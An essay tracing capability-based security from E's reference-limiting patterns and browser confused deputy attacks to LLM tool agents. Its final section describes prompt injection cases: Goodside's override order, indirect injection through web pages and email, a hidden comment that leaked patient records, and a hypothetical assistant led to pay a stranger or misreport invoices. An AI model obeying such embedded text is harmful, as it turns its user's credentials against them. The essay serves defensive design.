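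E has a few magic names too, such as `true` and `throw`. Miller admits that they depart from his model but considers them mostly harmless because they provide no authority.

The main drawback of these restrictions is that they make old code hard to reuse. Joe-E, a later subset of Java, rejects any code that breaks the rules, and Miller expects little existing Java to pass. The J-Kernel project tried to accommodate old code by changing how Java loaded classes, so that programs couldn't reach dangerous ones. The J-Kernel stopped running when Java 1.2 no longer let programs override the import of system classes.

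### Five patterns for limiting a reference

A plain reference gives its holder full use of an object for as long as the holder keeps the reference. To grant less access, E programmers write a small object that sits between the holder and the original object. Developers of language-model agents adopted some of these access-limiting patterns in 2025 and 2026.

The simplest is the *facet*, an object that offers only some of the operations of another. In pseudocode, a read-only facet for a file looks like this:

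```
make_reader(file):
    object reader:
        on read():  return file.read()
    return reader
```

Alice gives Bob `reader` and keeps `file`. If Bob sends `write` to `reader`, the message fails because `reader` has no such operation, and Bob can't extract `file` from `reader`'s private variables. Facets can also divide an object's powers. Miller's example is a counter with one facet that can only increase the count and another that can only decrease it.

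A facet doesn't let Alice change her mind later. For that she needs a *revocable forwarder*, which Miller calls a caretaker:

```
make_revocable(target):
    enabled = true
    object forwarder:
        on any message m:
            if enabled:  return the result of sending m to target
            otherwise:   fail
    object gate:
        on disable():  enabled = false
    return forwarder, gate
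```

Alice gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the gate. This slightly simplifies Redell's 1974 design, in which the owner revoked access by destroying the intermediate object. Here, when Alice revokes access, the forwarder still exists but stops passing messages on, and an `enable` operation could restart it. A programmer can write this code without changing the operating system or the language. Only Alice relies on the code, and a mistake in it can lead to misuse only of what Alice gave it.

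The forwarder has a gap. Suppose Bob asks Carol for something and the answer includes a direct reference to another object, Dave. That reference doesn't go through the forwarder, so Bob still has it after Alice sends `disable`. Carol might even return a reference to Carol. A *membrane* closes the gap by putting a forwarder around every reference that crosses it:

```
make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true
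    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data:  return x
        object forwarder:
            on any message m with arguments a, b, ...:
                if not enabled:  fail
                result = send m to x with wrap(a), wrap(b), ...
                return wrap(result)
        return forwarder
    object gate:
        on disable():  enabled = false
    return wrap(target), gate
```

All the forwarders share one `enabled` variable, so a single message to the gate disables them together. The membrane wraps arguments as well as results, because Bob could otherwise send Carol a direct reference that the two would later use to communicate. If the membrane was their only connection to begin with, this wrapping prevents the problem Rajunas and colleagues warned about, in which two programs set up a second connection before the owner cuts the original one. Plain data passes through unwrapped, since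 Alice can't take back what Bob has already learned. Miller adds that this simple version is too inefficient for practical use.

Sometimes an object must carry a reference that it shouldn't be able to use. Morris's solution was a pair of operations, a *sealer* and an *unsealer*. The sealer puts a reference in a box that only the matching unsealer can open. One way to write them is:

```
make_seal_pair():
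    slot = empty
    seal(x):
        object box:
            on open():  slot = x
        return box
    unseal(box):
        slot = empty
        box.open()
        x = slot
        slot = empty
        if x is empty:  fail
        return x
    return seal, unseal
```

Alice can seal her reference to Carol and ask Bob to deliver the box to Dave, who has the unsealer. If Bob sends `open` to the box, this only copies the reference into `slot`, a variable that Bob can't read. A fake box leaves `slot` empty, so `unseal` fails. Miller compares the sealer and unsealer to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. Morris described his version before anyone had published public-key encryption.

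The *powerbox* brings the user into the system. On ordinary systems, as Habitat Chronicles explains, Microsoft Word is in the same position as `cp`, because the Open File dialog gives it the name of the user's document as a string. A powerbox returns a reference to the chosen file instead:

```
object powerbox:
    on request_file():
        name = the file that the user picks in the dialog
        return files.lookup(name)
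```

The powerbox has access to all of the user's files, while the application starts with none and can only request that the file dialog open. When the user chooses a file, that choice also grants the application access to it. This avoids a separate security question, which Habitat Chronicles says people soon learn to answer "yes" without thinking.

CapDesk, a desktop that Marc Stiegler wrote in E, worked this way. A related system, Polaris, applied the idea to ordinary Windows programs. It ran Excel under a separate account with few rights and gave that account access to the spreadsheet the user had opened. Miller reports that people using Polaris regularly left macros enabled, because a malicious spreadsheet could no longer access much.

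CapDesk itself still had all of the user's authority, so a flaw in it put everything the user could access at risk. Some programs also need lasting access that a single click can't grant. An email program has to reach the mail server and the address book, and Miller considers it the worst case among the programs that ordinary people use regularly. His evidence that the approach works comes mainly from prototypes. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed one of them, a web browser, and found many vulnerabilities.

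### Calculating what Bob can do

These patterns show the difference between permission and authority. If Bob can reach Carol only through a revocable forwarder, he never has permission to use Carol directly, but he has authority over Carol while the forwarder is enabled.

Miller considers how to check a policy that Bob must never gain access to Carol. He calls a checking method safe if it never approves an arrangement in which Bob could gain that access.

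| What the reviewer works out | Difficulty | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's permissions now | trivial | no |
| all permissions Bob might get, judging only by the arrows | easy | no |
| the authority Bob will really have (EA) | intractable | yes |
| an upper limit on that authority, judging only by the arrows (TA) | easy | yes |
| an upper limit that also uses the known behaviour of some objects (BA) | "interesting" | yes |

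The three sets of authority fit inside one another:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If access from Bob to Carol is missing from BA, it must also be missing from EA, so the reviewer can approve the policy without predicting everything that every program will do. The same is true of TA, but TA is often much too large because it is based only on the arrows. As far as the arrows show, the forwarder might give Bob its own reference to Carol, and Alice could never withdraw that access. BA can also take into account the forwarder's code, which shows that it won't do this. A reviewer using BA can therefore approve arrangements that they would have to reject using TA.

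The reviewer then has to understand the code. Miller replies that programs like the forwarder are usually short, and he cites SCOLL, a tool that had calculated limits of this kind for the forwarder from simplified descriptions of what each object does. But his example strengthens an objection Saltzer and Schroeder raised in 1975. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert had proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a given object. Alice's precaution of using a forwarder made revocation easy to program, but it would also keep Bob off Carol's list, so reviewing who had access was still difficult.

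### The three myths

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues reject three common claims: that access control lists and capabilities are formally equivalent, that capability systems can't enforce confinement, and that capabilities can't be revoked. They answer the first claim with an argument about which way the lists' references point and a comparison of the systems on seven properties.

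A forwarder or a membrane makes it possible to revoke a capability, contrary to the claim that capabilities cannot be revoked. Miller explains that researchers who looked only at permissions could miss this, because Bob still had his reference to the forwarder after Alice disabled it, so by that measure she had revoked nothing.

Miller's thesis illustrates confinement with a pocket calculator. A buyer who doesn't trust the manufacturer can still safely enter financial secrets, because no wires come out of the box. In E, the supplier sends only the code for a calculator. The customer's system turns the code into a running object and supplies every reference it starts with, so the calculator has no connection to the supplier unless the customer provides one. This confinement works only for new objects, because the customer can't tell what else a calculator that is already running refers to.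 It also doesn't stop Lampson's covert channels, which Miller leaves out of his analysis.

Earl Boebert had set a harder test in 1984. A program with "secret" clearance must be able to send information to one with "top secret" clearance, but nothing may flow back. He pointed out that the lower program could send the higher one a capability, and the higher program could then use it to write downwards. Miller's solution confines both programs and connects them through a variable that holds only integers, so a capability can't get through. The lower program gets a facet that can write to the variable, and the higher program gets one that can read it.

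Miller and colleagues use the following properties to compare systems. The examples come from the systems discussed so far.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No designation without authority | Anything that identifies a resource also carries the right to use it | `cp` receives file names, which carry no rights |
| Dynamic subject creation | Subjects can create other subjects | A 1966 program could create an inferior sphere |
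| Subject-aggregated authority management | The power to edit rights is grouped by subject | An access control list groups it by file |
| No ambient authority | A subject selects which right it is using | Tymshare's compiler couldn't select one |
| Composability of authorities | Resources can also be subjects | An object in E both receives and sends messages |
| Access-controlled delegation channels | A subject needs access to another before passing it a right | Cal-TSS had no such requirement |
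| Dynamic resource creation | Subjects can create new resources | A Unix user can create a file |

Object-capability systems have all seven properties. The argument still depends partly on what counts as a capability system. Miller and colleagues defend the object-capability model as the "true" one because every major capability system they know of uses object references. But as Miller accepts in his thesis, a system that lets programs pass rights to one another without a prior connection does have trouble with confinement. Critics who had such a system in mind were right about it but wrong to extend the conclusion to designs like E and KeyKOS. Miller and colleagues also claim that pure capability systems are much better at avoiding confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that this benefit has limits.

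### References between machines

Within one machine, E's software prevents programs from forging references. It can't control other machines, so references between machines depend on cryptography. E groups objects into *vats*, each roughly a running process and its objects. Each vat has a public-private key pair, and a short fingerprint of the public key identifies the vat.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are in three vats on different machines, and Alice introduces Bob to Carol. In the simplified version that Miller gives, the introduction works like this:

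1. Carol's vat has already chosen a large random number to stand for Carol. Miller calls it a *Swiss number*, after the popular idea that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use it.
2. Alice's vat sends Bob's vat the fingerprint of Carol's vat, some hints about where to find it on the network, and the Swiss number.
3. Bob's vat contacts the machine it finds there, checks its public key against the fingerprint, and makes it prove that it has the private key.
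4. The two vats set up an encrypted connection. Only then does Bob's vat reveal the Swiss number, so an impostor doesn't learn it.
5. Bob receives a reference to a *proxy*, a local object that forwards messages over the connection to Carol.

This method needs existing connections between Alice's vat and the other two. To make the first connection, a vat can write the fingerprint, location hints and Swiss number as a string beginning with `captp://`. Someone can read the string over the phone or send it in an encrypted email, and anyone who has the string can use it.

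A secret string of this kind still combines designation with permission. If Tymshare had identified its files only by such strings, a user who didn't know the string for the billing records could not have named them as the debugging file. But the permission can spread in ways that a protected reference prevents. An object in E can use a local reference but can't read it as a number or write it out. A Swiss number is plain data, so a person can copy it from a screen, and a program can send it through a membrane or through the integer channel that defeated Boebert's attack.

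Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, used unguessable numbers for capabilities within each machine as well as between machines, so it had the weaker protection everywhere. E has the stronger protection among objects in the same vat and the weaker kind only across the network.

Confinement fails when the programs run on separate machines. A customer can't inspect a supplier's computer to see what else it is connected to, and has to trust whoever runs it. The one-way channel also fails, because a "secret" program running on its own machine can send all its keys and Swiss numbers to the "top secret" program, which can then impersonate it. Miller argues that no access control system can prevent this between machines that don't trust each other, because any channel that carries bits can also carry secrets.

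Revocation still works, but Alice has to decide where to put the forwarder. If it is on her machine, she can be sure of disabling it, but every message from Bob to Carol has to pass through that machine. If it is on Carol's machine, the messages take a shorter route, but a network failure may stop Alice's `disable` message from arriving. For this case, Miller proposes a forwarder that disables itself after losing contact with Alice for a set time, which limits how long Bob can keep access after she decides to revoke it.

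## 2009 to 2016: confused web browsers and a proof of what capabilities cannot prevent

A web browser holds the user's logins and also follows instructions from every site the user visits. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on Tyler Close's website about capability security, says the browser is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it can't specify whose authority a request should use. The diagnosis is older than the essay, and a reading list Miller posted to a web standards mailing list credits Kragen Sitaker with one of the earliest versions, from August 2000.

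### Two attacks through a browser

Many sites recognize a logged-in user by a *cookie*, a piece of data that the site gives the browser at login. Cookies were a form of ambient authority because browsers at the time attached a site's cookies to every request they sent there, no matter what had prompted the request.

In *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), a page from one site makes the browser send a damaging request to another. Suppose the target is a stockbroker:

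1. The user logs in to the broker's site, which gives the browser a cookie.
2. The user then opens an attacker's page. It contains a hidden form, addressed to the broker, with an order to sell all the user's shares. A script on the page submits the form.
3. The browser sends the form and attaches the broker's cookie.
4. The broker's server finds a valid cookie and sells the shares.

The browser is the deputy. The attacker's page designates the action, and the browser carries it out using the user's authority to trade, even though the attacker never sees the cookie.

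*Clickjacking* makes the user press a real button without knowing it. Suppose the user has access to a page with a button that starts a webcam recording:

1. The attacker builds a page with a simple game on it.
2. Over the game, the attacker places a transparent frame, which is a window that displays another site's page, and gives it the address of the webcam page.
3. The browser requests the webcam page with the user's cookie, so the frame contains a working button. The attacker has lined it up with a spot in the game where the user will want to click.
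4. The user clicks on the game, and the browser delivers the click to the invisible button.

The browser is again the deputy. The attacker's page designates the webcam page, and the browser loads it with the user's authority. Waterken treats the two attacks as variants of one problem. In CSRF, the attacker benefits from what the request does, while in clickjacking the attacker benefits from where the private button appears on the screen.

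Some early proposals against clickjacking would have banned display tricks that use frames or transparency. But an attacker can do without either by getting the user to play a clicking game and switching the browser to the dangerous page just before a click. A ban that covered this would have to restrict ordinary links between pages.

In the most popular defence against CSRF, the broker's site puts a long random secret in its order form and rejects any order that arrives without it. The attacker's page can still send a form to the broker, but it can't fill in the secret. This defence doesn't stop clickjacking, because the page in the invisible frame is the genuine one and already contains the secret. Waterken's remedy is to put a secret in the page's address as well, so that the attacker can't load the page. Close's *Web-key* turned this into a general convention for web addresses that carry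 permission. A web-key does much the same job as the Swiss number in E.

### Why a third party matters

Another defence is the Origin header, a line the browser adds to a request to name the site whose page made it. In the example above, the header would name the attacker's site, so the broker's server could refuse the order. Adam Barth, who worked on browser security, favoured this method, but Miller objected that it "merely moves the original problem around".

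Close made the general case in *ACLs Don't* (2009), which Hewlett-Packard issued as a technical report after a security conference rejected it. He argued that access control lists can't make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two *principals* (parties, such as users, programs or websites, that a system treats as having their own rights). The information needed to decide correctly is lost as messages pass from one principal to the next.

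In an email to web standards developers, Close (2009) worked through a case with three websites. A photo site and a printing site both keep their files with a storage service, which decides who may use a file by looking at the origin of each request. To print a picture:

1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
2. The printing site creates an empty file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with its address, which ends in `job123`.
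3. The photo site asks the storage service to copy `photo123` to `job123`.

A dishonest printing site can instead reply in step 2 with the address of `photo456`, another of the user's pictures. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy `photo123` to `photo456`. The photo site is allowed to change `photo456`, so the storage service overwrites it.

The photo site is now the deputy, and the Origin header identifies it correctly. That would be enough if only the photo site and the storage service were involved, because the photo site would have chosen both files. But when the printing site supplies one of the addresses, the request uses the photo site's rights on a file the printing site chose, and the storage service has no record of which site chose which file. This wouldn't matter if the three trusted each other completely. Close concluded that a site can't safely put a third party's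 identifier into a request when the server authorizes requests by their origin.

Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, replied that the photo site should not have trusted the identifier. Close asked what check the site should have made. The site could refuse the address of any of the user's photos, but this check has the same weakness as Hardy's checks on file names. The site might also have permission to write to another printing company's job file, which the check would not protect.

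With web-keys, the messages keep the same format and the photo site needs no extra check. The storage service accepts any request that includes a file's secret address, regardless of who sent it. The printing site has the address of `job123` because it created that file, but it can't put the address of `photo456` in the reply because it doesn't have it.

Java and Microsoft's .NET had tried to recover the lost information by inspecting the *call stack*, the record of which pieces of code are waiting for others to finish. Before a sensitive action, the system checks that all the code on the stack has permission for it. *Beyond stack inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes the flaw that earlier researchers had found. Code that has finished is no longer on the stack, but it may still have influenced what happens next. The check would miss the printing site for the same reason,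 because that site has finished replying before the photo site requests the copy.

Close thought browsers were even worse placed, because they distinguish only between sites, while one page may contain small programs from several authors. Van Kesteren (2009) suggested putting each program in a sandboxed frame with its own origin, so that it could communicate with the main page only through messages. This would separate programs by different authors on one page, but it wouldn't help in Close's photo example, where the parties already have separate origins.

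Close's argument applies to systems that decide whether to allow a request based on who sent it, but a request can carry more than the sender's identity. In the 2026 mailing-list discussion that Miller started, Karp pointed to zcaps and Macaroons, which are digital certificates that identify a resource and list delegated permissions. Miller replied that zcaps are a capability system and that Macaroons are closer to capabilities than to access control lists.

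### A small language for testing the claim

Web-keys stop the printing site from choosing which file the photo site overwrites, but they don't control what the photo site writes in its own files. If the photo site copied a print job's title from the printing site's reply into its records, the printing site would decide part of what goes into those records without designating any file. In 2016, Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities don't prevent such attacks.

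They did so in a very small programming language. Its memory consists of *references*, each of which stores one value and belongs to a principal. For each reference there is a separate capability to read it and to write it. The language ranks principals by authority, although some pairs may have no order between them. A program is a series of blocks, each of which runs as a particular principal. A block running as principal P may write to reference r only if

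P ≥ owner(r)

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high as". Any block may read a reference if it has the read capability, so the results concern tampering and not the leaking of secrets.

Rajani and colleagues enforce this rule in two ways. Under access control, the system checks the rule when a block tries to write. Under capabilities, the system stops a block from obtaining a write capability that its principal may not use. Unlike E, this system inspects every value a block computes, which takes a lot of computation but works even in a language that lets programs calculate memory addresses. Firefox used a similar filter for objects passing from one website's code to another's.

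Access control permits everything that a program may do under capabilities, and more. For example, if a block stores a write capability that it has no right to use, and never uses it, access control lets the block finish but the capability rule stops it. The proof of this difference supports Miller and colleagues' rejection of the Equivalence Myth. Chander and colleagues had earlier proved capability lists and access control lists equivalent, but in a model where a program could designate an object without having any right to it.

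### When a program is free from confused deputy attacks

Nobody had formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks before, as far as Rajani and colleagues knew. Their definition leaves a gap in the program where an attacker can insert any code, which runs with the attacker's own rank. It also fixes a set of references that the attacker would like to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever the attacker inserts, at least one of these conditions holds for each of those references when the program finishes:

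- **No control:** the reference would have ended with the same value whatever else the attacker had inserted.
- **Direct write:** the attacker's code, running alone with the attacker's rights, could have left that same value in the reference.

A confused deputy attack requires that the attacker have some control over the value but be unable to write it directly. The definition covers only runs that finish, so a system can satisfy it by halting the program, even though this lets an attacker block honest work.

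In the following examples, the attacker has the lowest rank, the deputy has the highest, and the attacker's code runs first. A reference called `protected` starts at 0, and only the deputy may write to it.

The compiler takes its source code and a capability for its output from two references that the user fills in:

```
output = read(output_slot)
write compile(read(source_slot)) to output
```

The attacker puts a write capability for `protected` in `output_slot` and some source code in `source_slot`. Under access control, `protected` ends up containing the compiled program. The attacker has control, because different source code would have produced a different result. The attacker also could not have written either result directly, so both conditions fail.

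Capabilities prevent this attack completely, because the run stops when the attacker's code tries to obtain the capability for `protected`. The attacker can pass on only capabilities for references he is himself allowed to write to, so the direct-write condition holds for any output he chooses.

In the *value attack*, the deputy copies a number from `inbox`, which the attacker may write to:

```
protected := read(inbox)
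```

If the attacker writes 42 to `inbox`, `protected` ends with 42, and if he writes 41, it ends with 41. Running alone, he could not have changed `protected` from 0. Both conditions fail again, and this time capabilities don't help, because the attacker passes only a number and the deputy's own code contains the write capability. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an SQL injection attack, in which a web server passes an attacker's input to a database that the attacker can't reach directly.

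With *implicit influence*, the attacker doesn't even supply the number:

```
if read(flag) then protected := 41
              else protected := 42
```

The attacker sets `flag` to true to get 41, or to false to get 42. He can't produce any other result, but he still chooses between two values he could not have written himself.

A fourth program gets its capability from memory:

```
target = read(target_slot)
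write read(inbox) to target
```

Suppose `target_slot` already contains a write capability for `protected` when the program starts. The attacker leaves the capability there and writes 42 to `inbox`, and the deputy copies 42 to `protected`. Rajani and colleagues call this an *initial heap attack*, where the heap is the program's memory.

The attacker gives the compiler the capability for its target, which they call *explicit designation*. In the other three programs, the deputy already has the capability, and the attacker influences only what it writes. They call this *implicit designation*, although one could object that, by Karp's definition, a deputy whose own code picks the target isn't confused. If implicit cases count, their proof refutes the claim that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack, but it leaves Hardy's solution to the compiler problem intact.

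### The conditions under which capabilities are enough

A high-ranking deputy can get a write capability for a protected reference in three ways: its programmer can write the capability into the code, the deputy can find it in memory, or the attacker can pass it. The capability rule prevents an attacker from passing it. To rule out the other two, Rajani and colleagues add two restrictions:

- The deputy's code contains no write capability for a protected reference that the attacker wants to change.
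- The memory contains no such capability when the program starts.

Rajani and colleagues prove that, under these restrictions, capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack. The proof works because nobody can ever obtain a capability for the protected references, so their values never change and the attacker can't control them. But this also means that the deputy can't write to anything protected, and Rajani and colleagues say that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's own solution violates the restrictions, because his compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file.

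Their definition allows an exception for this sort of case. In the full version of the compiler example, the service also calculates a charge from the source code and records it in the billing file. A customer who submits a longer program may change the charge, and the service intends this. The programmer can mark such a block as *endorsed*, which means that it acts on the other party's input on purpose. The definition then applies separately to each unbroken run of blocks without an endorsement:

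| Block | Runs as | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|
| the attacker's code | attacker | no |
| compile the source and write the output | compiler | no |
| calculate the charge and write it to the billing file | compiler | yes |

The compiler still fails the test under access control because the attacker's code and the compiling block together allow the original attack. The billing block no longer contributes to the failure. The program passes with capabilities.

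Endorsement depends on the programmer's judgement. The definition doesn't cover whether the charge is correct, and a programmer could remove the value attack from the analysis by endorsing the line that copies the number.

### Tracking where a value came from

*Provenance tracking*, which CaMeL later applied to agents, records which principals have influenced a value. Rajani and colleagues' version starts from ordinary access control and adds a label to every value. A constant in the code gets the highest label. When a block reads a reference, the label on the result drops to include the reference's owner. If principals are in a simple ranking, the label is the lowest-ranked owner whose memory contributed to the value.

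Before a block without an endorsement writes to a reference r, the system checks both the write capability and the new value:

lowest(label of capability, label of value) ≥ owner(r)

In the value attack, the 42 comes from `inbox`, so it has the attacker's label. That label ranks below the owner of `protected`, so the system halts the program. In the compiler attack, the capability comes from `output_slot` and also gets a low label. A user can still name his own file for the output, because the file's owner ranks no higher than the label.

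This version, *explicit provenance tracking*, misses implicit influence. The values 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's code and have the highest label, although the attacker chose between them. *Full provenance tracking* therefore also labels the branch that the program is in:

lowest(label of capability, label of value, label of branch) ≥ owner(r)

When the deputy tests `flag`, the branch takes on the attacker's label, and the system stops the program from writing either number to `protected`. The branch label returns to its earlier level when the branch ends.

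Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking, with no restrictions on the deputy's code or on memory, prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language except where the programmer has endorsed the attacker's influence. Explicit tracking has a weaker guarantee, which still requires that the deputy's code contain no write capabilities for protected references. Such capabilities are allowed in memory that the attacker can write to, because anything the deputy reads from there gets a low label.

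Full tracking enforces *information flow integrity*, a stronger property than the definition requires. Under this property, the contents of memory that the attacker can write to must not affect the contents of memory that he can't write to. This rules out every confused deputy attack, but also some programs in which no attacker takes part. For example, a program with no gap for an attacker's code might copy a setting from a low-ranking reference to a high-ranking one. This program is harmless by the definition, but both kinds of tracking stop it.

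The table shows what happens to the programs above and to three harmless ones. The first four rows give the result if the attacker attempts the attack.

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compiler attack | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| value attack | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| implicit influence | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
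| initial heap attack | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| harmless: deputy always writes 1 to `protected` | runs | may halt | runs | runs |
| harmless: copy from low to high, no attacker | runs | runs | halts | halts |
| harmless: low value selects 41 or 42 for a high reference, no attacker | runs | runs | runs | halts |

The program that always writes 1 halts under capabilities only if the attacker's code tries to obtain a forbidden capability. The attempt stops the whole run, although the attacker could not have affected the value written. The program also breaks the restrictions that the capability guarantee depends on, because its code contains a write capability for `protected`.

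Rajani and colleagues built no system and give no timings. They expect provenance tracking to slow programs more than their capability rule does, and full tracking to slow them far more than explicit tracking. Provenance tracking also leaves work for the programmer. The amount the compiler charges depends on the customer's source code, so it has a low label, and even full tracking would stop the compiler from recording it unless someone had endorsed that block of code.

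## From 2022: whether a language model with tools is a confused deputy by construction

Anything a language model has read may affect any word it produces, so a reader can't point to the line where an attacker's value reaches the deputy's write, as they can in Rajani and colleagues' small programs. Programmers began to treat this as a security problem in September 2022.

### The first prompt injections

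On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions above it and output "Haha pwned!!" instead. GPT-3 followed that order, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the attack after SQL injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep a database command separate from a visitor's input. Willison wanted GPT-3 to have similarly separate slots for instructions and data. OpenAI already had a model with such slots, but attacks placed in the data slot still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April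 2023, he thought separate slots would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language models of the time.

In Goodside's examples, the person who typed the prompt was also the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and instructions on the page affected it even when the user couldn't see them. The paper also described possible attacks on assistants that handle email. A message could make an assistant collect its owner's personal data and send it out, or forward the message to other people whose assistants would then do the same. The attacker might only have to state a goal, since a model could work out the steps.

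### The argument

Suppose Ruth runs a small business and has an assistant of this kind. Its model can call four tools: `read_mail()`, `mark_read(message)`, `send_email(to, body)` and `pay_invoice(account, amount)`. The application holds the password for her mailbox and an access token for her bank. She asks the assistant to go through her mail, pay what is due and summarize the rest. The inbox contains an invoice from her print shop, a reminder from her landlord that the lease runs out on Friday, and a message from a stranger trying to steal her money.

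The claim that this assistant is a confused deputy *by construction* means that the problem comes from the way such assistants work, with no need for a programmer's slip. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Ruth's instructions and the stranger's message reach the model through one channel, and the model doesn't reliably keep them apart.
2. The model designates things by writing strings, such as an account number.
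3. The dispatcher runs each call with Ruth's standing credentials, whatever text led the model to write it.
4. Therefore, anyone whose text the model reads can designate something, and the application will use Ruth's permissions on it.

The conclusion is only that the attack can work, so it holds even if some attempts fail. In his post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C similarly describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, he writes, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He presents this as his view and doesn't offer a proof.

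### Which premises are about the model

The first premise is mainly about the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) has a definition that makes it easier to test. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a system separates commands from data if it meets three conditions:

- Trusted software classifies each input by the channel it came through or some other fixed property, without judging its wording.
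- The system can check the classification before it acts, and an attacker can't change it.
- No input classified as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

Ruth's application could meet the first two conditions. It knows that the stranger's message came from `read_mail`, so it can label the message as a tool result. But it fails the third, because the label is only one more input that affects the model's next word.

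This describes current models, but future models may work differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several research directions, including blocks of input that can't act as instructions and attention mechanisms that account for where text came from. (Attention is the part of the model that determines how much each earlier word affects the next.) According to the survey, the hard part is making the labels affect the model's behavior.

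Even a perfect separation would leave Ruth exposed. The stranger could send an ordinary-looking invoice with his own account number on it and no instructions. The model would follow Ruth's request to pay what is due, and copy the account number from the message just as it does for the printer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) both warn that outside data can corrupt a tool's arguments even when the agent has followed no outside instruction. The argument therefore needs only a weaker first premise, that the stranger's text can affect what the model writes in a tool call, which is hard to avoid in an assistant that pays invoices from the mail.

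The second premise depends on the software as well as the model. A model can only write text, so some string has to pass from it to the dispatcher, but the dispatcher determines what the string can refer to. On a mailing list, Karp (2026), in *String processing errors*, worked through a similar problem with file names. Alice wants Bob to have access to everything in a folder called `/data`. If her computer adds whatever Bob types to the folder's name, he can type `../etc/passwd`, where `..` means "go up one folder", and reach the system's list of accounts. Karp suggested that Alice instead keep a table that pairs names with capabilities. Bob's string then selects an entry, and there is no entry for `../etc/passwd`. Niki Aimable Niyikiza, whose post about file paths written by language models had started the discussion, called this the difference between construction and selection.

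Ruth's `pay_invoice` makes the model a confused deputy by construction, because it accepts any well-formed account number. It could instead accept a *handle*, a short label such as `supplier_3` that trusted software looks up in a private table. The model would still write a string, but that string could refer only to entries in the table.

The third premise is only about the software. It holds for many agents in practice. Mellafe Zuvic found that the default dispatchers of popular frameworks run a tool with any well-formed argument values the model writes. But a developer can change this, as the security firm Quarkslab demonstrated with a medical assistant it built for the purpose. The assistant had a tool that took a patient's number and returned that patient's records. A logged-in patient asked for patient 2's records and got them. Quarkslab then told the model to give out only the logged-in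 patient's records. This stopped the direct request, but it didn't stop an attack through a web page about a diabetes study, in which a hidden comment said that the study required patient 2's history.

Changing the tool worked. The tool could either compare the requested number with the login session, or have no number parameter and take the patient's identity from the session. Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so the test is poor evidence of how easily a hidden comment can mislead newer models, but the repair works with any model. It is harder to apply to Ruth's payments because her login session doesn't identify the payee. The payee changes with each invoice, and for a new supplier the mail may be the only source of that information.

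David C passes on a more general rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant would then lose access to `pay_invoice` as soon as it opened the stranger's message, and the attack would fail. But it would also lose access when it opened the printer's invoice, since the printer has no right to take money from Ruth's account either.

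"By construction" therefore fairly describes an assistant with general-purpose tools and standing credentials, but it is too strong for language models in general. Developers can change what a string may refer to and which credentials the dispatcher uses, although for some jobs this removes the feature people wanted.

### Three attacks on the assistant

Whether references would help Ruth depends on what the stranger's message tries to do.

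| What the stranger supplies | His message | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| the payee | an invoice with his account number | pays him |
| the content | a note saying that the printer has changed banks | emails the "new" account number to Ruth's bookkeeper |
| the choice of action | a request to clear away old notices about the lease | marks the landlord's reminder as read |

References can stop the first attack, but they need a slightly different design from the one in Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user had no capability for the billing file, so he had nothing to pass to the compiler. The stranger has rights over his own bank account and could supply a valid reference to it, but he has no right to take money out of Ruth's. A reference that protects her must therefore fix both the source and the destination of the payment, for example by allowing transfers only from her account to the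 printer's. In E, this would be a facet of her account. If the assistant has one such reference for each supplier and no general payment tool, it cannot pay the stranger.

Somebody has to create a reference for each new supplier, though. If the assistant can do this from an invoice, the stranger can become a supplier by sending one. References also don't show whether the printer's bill is correct, but a facet could limit how much the printer receives each month.

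The same reasoning applies to email addresses. To have Ruth's contracts emailed to him, the stranger has to supply his address, and an assistant that can email only her existing contacts can't send anything to it.

In the second attack, the recipient is legitimate. Ruth wants the assistant to write to her bookkeeper, so it rightly has a reference for doing so, and the stranger influences only the text. This is Rajani and colleagues' value attack in another setting. References don't stop it, but they do limit whom the false information can reach. That limit helps little against the kind of worm Greshake and colleagues described, since the worm would spread through Ruth's regular contacts. A narrower reference might let the assistant send the bookkeeper only amounts and dates, much as Miller's integer channel kept capabilities out, but most of what people write in emails won't fit that format.

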